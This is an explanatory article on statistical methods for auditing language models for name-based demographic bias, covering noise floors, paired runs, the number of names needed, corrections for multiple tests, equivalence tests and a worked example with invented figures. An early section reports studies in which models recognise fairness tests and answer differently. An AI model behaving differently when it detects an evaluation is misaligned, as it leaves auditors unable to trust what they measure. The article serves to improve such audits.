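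There is some direct evidence that recognizing a test changes a model's answers. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the influence of their own values on their answers. That bias wasn't demographic, but Gao and Kreiss studied gender and found that prompts resembling a gender-bias test made six open models use "they" more and "he" less. This can happen without a model recognizing that it is being tested, since it may simply have learned that certain answers follow certain kinds of prompt.

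Lukk offers both explanations for the equal splits and a third, that an equal split is the right answer when appeals differ only in the name. Lukk found that models rarely split the money equally when otherwise identical claimants had different reasons for needing it, and took this as a sign that models treat race and gender specially. But this is a weak control, because the reason for someone's need is arguably relevant to who should get help.

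Vohra and Ravikiran's control is better. They gave models four copies of an application that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models tied all of these, as they did all the copies that differed only in racially distinctive names. This favours the third explanation, at least when ties are allowed. It doesn't rule out recognition, because the models usually described the hobby prompts as fairness tests too.

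A tie between applications that differ only in the name can't reveal a preference. Varying the applicants' quality gives the model a real choice and draws attention away from the names. The auditor then rotates the names so that each group's names appear on each application equally often.

| Prompt | Strongest application | Second | Third | Weakest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
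| 2 | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic |
| 3 | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
| 4 | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White |

Averaging over all four prompts gives a fair comparison, which no single prompt does. However, differences in quality add variation, so the auditor needs more prompts to detect the same bias.

It is hard to measure whether the disguise works. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their earlier prompts and asked what each was for. In one version, the models chose from a list of purposes that included testing for fairness or demographic bias. In the other, they answered in their own words. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the models identified as fairness tests.

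| Prompt | Chosen from a list | In their own words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same application, names from four racial groups | 100 | 89 |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100 | 89 |
| Different applications, names from four racial groups | 70 | 2 |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74 | 5 |

The prompts in the last row contain no racial or gender contrast, yet the models labelled 74% of them fairness tests when that was one of the listed answers. Including that answer in the list evidently led the models to choose it. The 2% for disguised prompts is more believable, but it may be too low, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

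The best question for checking whether a model detects an audit also differs between models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish evaluations from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Questions that worked well for one model could perform close to chance on another, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each model. An auditor who reuses a question from another study may wrongly conclude that the tested model doesn't detect the audit.

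*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that activation probes meant to detect whether Llama 3.1 recognizes a test may respond to the layout typical of benchmarks. An auditor can learn more by running the same names through prompts that are obviously tests and prompts that disguise the test, then comparing the gaps between names in each set, because a model's recognition of a test matters only if it changes how the model treats people.

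## Separating a group effect from noise

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, because the software picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose a screening model recommends an interview for Emily and rejects the same résumé under the name Lakisha. The model might also have rejected Emily on a second try. An auditor has to know how much the answers vary when the name stays the same before attributing the difference to the name.

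### The noise floor

For a yes-or-no question, the noise floor is the probability that two runs of the same prompt disagree. If the model says yes with probability p, the chance of a yes followed by a no is p(1 − p), and the reverse order is equally likely, so

noise floor = 2p(1 − p)

The floor is 50% when p is 50%, but only 9.5% when p is 95%. Borderline cases are therefore the noisiest.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often clinical agents, AI systems that make a series of decisions about a patient, change their decisions when the input stays the same. The study ran 16 invented cases ten times each on its main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, without changing any of the text, including the patient's description. Two runs of the same case disagreed on a given decision 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for transfer to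 intensive care and 17.9% for whether to advise caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for that last decision, so some of its instability may come from an unclear question.

Across six models, the noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest values. An auditor therefore can't assume that a noise floor measured on one model or question applies to another.

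Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token, doesn't reliably solve the problem. It removed all disagreement in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but answers from one model they reached through a hosting company still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. Hosting companies process many users' requests together, which can slightly change the rounding in the calculations.

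### Why the direction of changes matters

It seems natural to compare the noise floor with the flip rate, the share of decisions that change when the name changes. But the flip rate is a poor measure of small biases. If the model says yes with probability p₀ for one name and p₁ for the other, then, as Bellibatlu and colleagues show,

flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (p₁ − p₀)²

Suppose a model interviews Emily 60% of the time and Lakisha 50% of the time. Two runs with the same name will disagree 48% of the time for Emily and 50% for Lakisha, so the average floor is 49%. Two runs with different names will disagree 50% of the time, which is the flip rate. A 10-point gap in interview rates therefore puts the flip rate only one point above the floor, so a flip rate close to the floor isn't evidence of fairness.

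Counting which name each change favours works much better. In 1,000 pairs of decisions, the model would choose only Emily about 300 times and only Lakisha about 200 times. If the name made no difference, the 500 disagreements should split about evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split as uneven as 300 to 200. McNemar's test calculates that probability. The test can still miss a bias that favours Emily on some résumés and Lakisha on others, because the opposing effects cancel out.

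### Pairing runs

Auditors can remove some of the noise by testing different names on the same résumé, so that differences between résumés cancel out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between the noise of rerunning a question and the noise of using a limited sample of questions. Comparing answers to the same question can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

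Researchers can also pair runs by using the same random seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws. If a model assigns nearly the same token probabilities with Emily in the prompt as with Lakisha, the same draws will usually produce the same answer, and most of the remaining differences will come from the name. In Young and Matthews' pain study, pairing helped with most of the models that answered without reasoning. It didn't help with any of those set to reason at length, probably because one different token early on can change everything after it. Some hosted models ignored the seed or didn't accept one.

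Name swaps run with the same seed need a baseline that also holds the seed fixed, because sharing a seed removes some of the random variation. In one of Young and Matthews' models, the decision to recommend a strong opioid changed in 16.0% of reruns with a new seed, but in only 8.6% of name swaps with the same seed. The decision changed in 18.9% of name swaps with different seeds, which is close to the rate for reruns.

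### Why more prompts cannot replace more names

Rerunning prompts reduces only the noise between runs. Suppose that an audit combines each of J names per group with each of I profiles, such as résumés, and runs each combination R times. The variance of the estimated difference between two groups is then approximately

variance = 2σ²_names / J + σ²_profiles / I + 2σ²_runs / (J × I × R)

Here σ_names is the standard deviation of scores between names in the same group, σ_profiles is how much the group difference varies between profiles, and σ_runs is how much repeated answers vary. The formula leaves out effects specific to particular combinations of name and profile. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true difference.

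If names within a group vary with a standard deviation of 0.10 and each group has two names, variation among names alone gives the difference between groups a standard error of √(2 × 0.10² / 2) = 0.10. With twenty names per group, it falls to about 0.03. The table also includes a σ_profiles of 0.20 and a σ_runs of 0.50.

| Names per group | Profiles | Runs | Total requests | Standard error from names | Total standard error |
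| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.104 |
| 20 | 25 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.060 |
| 20 | 50 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.044 |

With two names per group, making ten times as many requests barely improves the estimate. Spreading the original 1,000 requests over twenty names nearly halves the error. Psychologists have the same problem when many participants respond to a few pictures or words. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that the chance of detecting a real effect in such experiments typically does not approach 100%, however many participants take part.

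Facchini's startup audit, for example, made 5,400 requests each time it tested a model, but used only three names for each combination of gender and origin. Facchini acknowledges that using so few names limits the comparisons between origins.

In Young and Matthews' first study, Gemma 3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men when only names signalled identity. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The other patients' ratings averaged 0.133 points above his but only 0.010 above Todd Walsh's. In Vohra and Ravikiran's data, by contrast, individual names hardly mattered. An auditor can run a pilot to estimate how much results vary between names (σ_names) and then decide how many names to use.

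### AgentFairBench

Morla and colleagues designed AgentFairBench to separate group effects from this kind of noise. It has 24 profiles of job applicants, 12 of loan applicants and 12 of emergency patients, none of which mentions a name, pronoun, age or location. The researchers gave each profile six names, one for each combination of two genders and three groups (White, Black and Hispanic). The names came from a pool of 30, five per combination. The model judged each name in a separate request, making a yes-or-no decision and giving a score from 0 to 100 for job applicants and from 1 to 5 for loan applicants and patients.

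The prompts came in five versions. One asked the model to decide directly, another to reason first, and a third to simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. A fourth let it answer that more information was needed, and the fifth controlled for the length of the reasoning instruction. Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, repeating the requests two or three times to measure noise. When the request was identical, Haiku gave the same score only 35% of the time, while Llama, at temperature zero, did so 97% of the time.

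### Why six groups look more different than two runs

In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the gap between the highest and lowest of each profile's six scores with the gap between two identical runs. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as substantial disparity. But six random scores usually span a wider range than two, even if the names have no effect.

The size of this distortion follows from a simple observation. A value x lies between the lowest and highest of k scores unless all k fall on the same side of it. If F(x) is the probability that one score is at or below x, then all k are at or below it with probability F(x)ᵏ, and all are above it with probability (1 − F(x))ᵏ. Adding up the remaining probability over every possible x gives the expected range:

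expected range of k scores = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, this gives 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six.

| Number of scores | Expected range | Compared with two scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.128σ | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.693σ | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.059σ | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.534σ | 2.25 |
| 10 | 3.078σ | 2.73 |

If two identical runs differ by 4 points on average, the scores of six equally treated groups will span about 9 points. The early draft's ratio of 2.4 came almost entirely from comparing the spread of six scores with the difference between two.

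Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model says yes at random 10% of the time, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but six answers are not all the same 47% of the time. An auditor who compared the two rates would find bias in a model that ignores names.

Morla and colleagues corrected for noise by using the repeated runs to simulate the range that six equally treated groups would have, allowing for some profiles being noisier than others. They then divided the observed range by the simulated one, so a ratio near 1 means the groups differ no more than they would by chance. The uncorrected ratio exceeded 1 in 32 of the 40 comparisons, and the corrected ratio did so in 10. Most of those 10 came from Llama, whose answers varied so little that its noise floor was close to zero, which made the ratio unreliable.

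### Detecting a small but consistent order

The range shows how far apart the six scores are, but not whether the same group tends to score lowest. If the noise were 10 points, a 2-point penalty for one group would hardly widen the range, but it could still appear in each group's average over many profiles.

Morla and colleagues therefore also used a randomization test. They calculated the average score for each of the six groups and measured the gap between the highest and lowest averages. Then they shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times, recalculating the gap each time. If the labels don't matter, the real gap should be similar in size to the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

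They ran this test for 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt. At a 5% threshold, 34 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 83% of the time even if no model responded to names, since 1 − 0.95³⁴ = 0.83. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × i / m, where i is its position in the list. That result and all those before it count as findings.

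For five p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Only the first passes under the stricter Holm method, which limits the chance of even one false alarm. Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable when looking for problems to investigate further, but Holm is a better fit for an audit in which a single false accusation would do serious harm.

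### What AgentFairBench found

The table shows the six combinations that stood out on either measure. The p-values include the correction for 34 tests.

| Model and domain | Prompt | Range compared with noise | 95% interval | p-value for a consistent order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet, hiring | Decide directly | 0.97 | 0.86 to 1.09 | **0.003** |
| Llama, hiring | Decide directly | 0.79 | 0.70 to 0.88 | **0.005** |
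| Fable, hiring | Simulated debate | 0.99 | 0.88 to 1.15 | **0.011** |
| Sonnet, hiring | Simulated debate | 0.90 | 0.77 to 1.12 | **0.042** |
| Llama, hiring | Reason first | **1.89** | 1.46 to 3.17 | 0.667 |
| Llama, lending | May request information | **2.40** | 1.22 to 13.83 | 1.000 |

In the last two rows, the scores varied more between names than between runs, but no group consistently did better or worse. Morla and colleagues don't rely on these two results, because their noise floors were unstable.

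In the first four rows, the models consistently favoured some groups, but by too little to widen the range. White men's names scored lowest in all four, and the highest and lowest group averages differed by only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Sonnet's direct yes-or-no decisions went in the same direction. It advanced 50.0% of applicants with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names.

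There were no such findings in lending or medicine, or for Haiku, the only Anthropic model tested in all three domains. Haiku's largest hiring gap was 4.5 points, with Black men's names lowest, but it narrowly missed the threshold for significance. Morla and colleagues had predicted that more elaborate prompts would steadily increase the disparities, but they did not.

The hiring result is some evidence of a group effect. When Morla and colleagues pooled the models and prompts, White men's names also came last in both halves of the hiring data, including the half with 12 profiles added later. The direction matches the preference for Black and female names that both Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and Marks found in recent models. But the four findings are not independent, because all the models saw the same profiles and the same five White men's names.

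If scores for names within a group had a standard deviation of 2 points, five names per group would give the group difference a standard error of √(2 × 2² / 5) = 1.3 points. A gap of 2 points could then easily come from the choice of names. The randomization test can't rule this out, because any effect specific to "Geoffrey Schroeder", the name human raters found hardest to pronounce, always counts towards the result for White men. White men's names still came last in three of the four cases without the two names containing Schroeder, so that surname alone probably doesn't explain the result.

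The number of findings also depended on which tests the correction covered. Morla and colleagues had planned to include every test, which would have left six findings. They then noticed that some tests used overlapping data and removed the duplicates, which left four. They disclose this change, which weakened their results.

### Planted disparities and equivalence tests

When an audit finds no significant difference, planted disparities like Vohra and Ravikiran's can show whether it was sensitive enough to find one. AgentFairBench includes a simulated model that deducts 25 points from Black women's scores, which the software must detect. This test is useful for catching programming errors, but passing it is little evidence that an audit could detect a 2-point gap, so an auditor should plant disparities of the size the audit needs to detect.

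An auditor can also calculate the smallest difference the audit would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors. With a standard error of 0.10, the audit will often miss differences smaller than 0.28. In simulations by Morla and colleagues, their hiring test detected a penalty equal to 0.8 standard deviations of run-to-run noise 98% of the time, and a penalty of 0.5 standard deviations 66% of the time. They recommend using 36 profiles with three runs each to detect the smaller penalty.

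An equivalence test combines two one-sided tests, as Lakens explains in *Equivalence Tests* (2017). One asks whether the data rule out an effect above the upper margin, and the other whether they rule out an effect below the lower margin. The margin should be the smallest effect that would matter. In practice, the groups count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval lies within the margins:

−margin < estimate − 1.645 × SE and estimate + 1.645 × SE < +margin

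SE is the standard error. The same model could pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 1, so the auditor should choose and justify the margin before seeing the data.

### An audit from raw numbers to conclusion

Suppose an employer's screening tool scores résumés from 0 to 100 and recommends an interview for anyone who scores at least 70. An auditor wants to know whether it treats Black women's names differently from White women's names. Before collecting data, the auditor chooses the average score as the main outcome and 2 points as the margin. In a separate conversation, the model identifies the intended race for every name.

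The auditor pairs each of the eight names per group with each of 40 résumés and runs every pair twice, for 1,280 requests. All the figures are invented. The table gives the average score for each name.

| White women's names | Average score | Black women's names | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emily | 71.9 | Lakisha | 70.9 |
| Allison | 72.6 | Ebony | 71.8 |
| Anne | 71.2 | Aisha | 69.6 |
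| Carrie | 72.3 | Keisha | 71.3 |
| Jill | 70.8 | Latoya | 70.2 |
| Kristen | 72.0 | Tamika | 72.0 |
| Laurie | 71.5 | Kenya | 70.6 |
| Meredith | 72.1 | Tanisha | 71.6 |
| **All eight** | **71.8** | **All eight** | **71.0** |

Black women's names scored 0.8 points lower on average. An audit that compared only Allison and Aisha would have found Aisha 3.0 points lower, while one that compared only Jill and Tamika would have found Tamika 1.2 points higher.

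The standard error has three sources:

- **Names:** The variances of the two columns are 0.354 and 0.694, which contribute (0.354 + 0.694) / 8 = 0.131.
- **Résumés:** The gap between the groups varies across résumés with a standard deviation of 2.0, which contributes 2.0² / 40 = 0.100.
- **Runs:** Repeated scores have a standard deviation of 4, which contributes 2 × 4² / (8 × 40 × 2) = 0.050.

The observed variation between names and between résumés already includes run-to-run noise, so adding the first two figures counts that noise twice. The auditor subtracts it once, which gives 0.131 + 0.100 − 0.050 = 0.181 and a standard error of √0.181 = 0.43.

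With all three sources of noise included, the gap is 1.9 standard errors from zero. Because there are so few names, the 95% interval extends about 2.1 standard errors each way, from 1.7 points lower for Black women's names to 0.1 points higher. The 90% interval stays within 1.5 points of zero, so the average scores are equivalent within the 2-point margin. If the auditor had considered only the noise between runs, the standard error would have been √0.050 = 0.22, and the gap would have been 3.6 standard errors from zero, which would have looked like overwhelming evidence of bias.

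The result for interview decisions is less certain. The auditor pairs each White name with one Black name, which gives 640 pairs of decisions. The two decisions differ in 77 pairs, or 12%, compared with 11% for identical reruns. Among these pairs, 44 favour the White name and 33 favour the Black name. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. The estimated gap in interview rates is 1.7 percentage points (11 / 640), but the 95% interval includes a gap of 4 points against Black women's names, even before allowing for variation between names and résumés.

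A correctly worded conclusion would be:

> With its current model and prompt, the tool scored the same 40 résumés 0.8 points lower on average under eight Black women's names than under eight White women's names. The 95% interval runs from 1.7 points lower to 0.1 points higher, so the gap may be due to chance. For names and résumés like these, an average gap of more than 2 points is unlikely. The audit cannot rule out a gap of 4 percentage points in interview rates.

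It would be wrong to report either that the tool is unbiased or that it discriminates against Black women. A larger audit might show that the gap is real but smaller than 2 points. A significance test checks whether there is any difference, and an equivalence test checks whether the difference could be large enough to matter, so the same data can show that a difference exists and that it is too small to matter.

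### What equal outputs leave open

Even a precise null result applies only to the prompts, names and outcomes in the audit. It is also weaker evidence of equal treatment when the model makes the same decision in nearly every case. Haiku approved 94% of the loan applications that Morla and colleagues had designed as borderline, so a favourable name could hardly have raised the approval rate. Llama approved 56% of the same applications and showed no consistent group difference, which is stronger evidence.

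Opposite effects can also cancel out, for example if a model favours White names for managerial jobs and Black names for social work. The auditor can check for this by testing whether the group difference varies between profiles by more than noise would explain, or by testing each type of job separately.

A probe on the model's activations during the screening task could help an auditor interpret equal outputs. If the probe can predict applicants' race, the model had the information available and still treated them equally. If it can't, the names may have been too weak a signal, or the probe may have missed the information. Successful prediction gives more reason to expect equal treatment of applicants whose race is obvious.

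Steering could then show whether that information can change a decision, and the result might lead the auditor to test more borderline applicants or other prompts. But as with Gemma's mortgage approvals, steering would not show how large a gap to expect in ordinary use.
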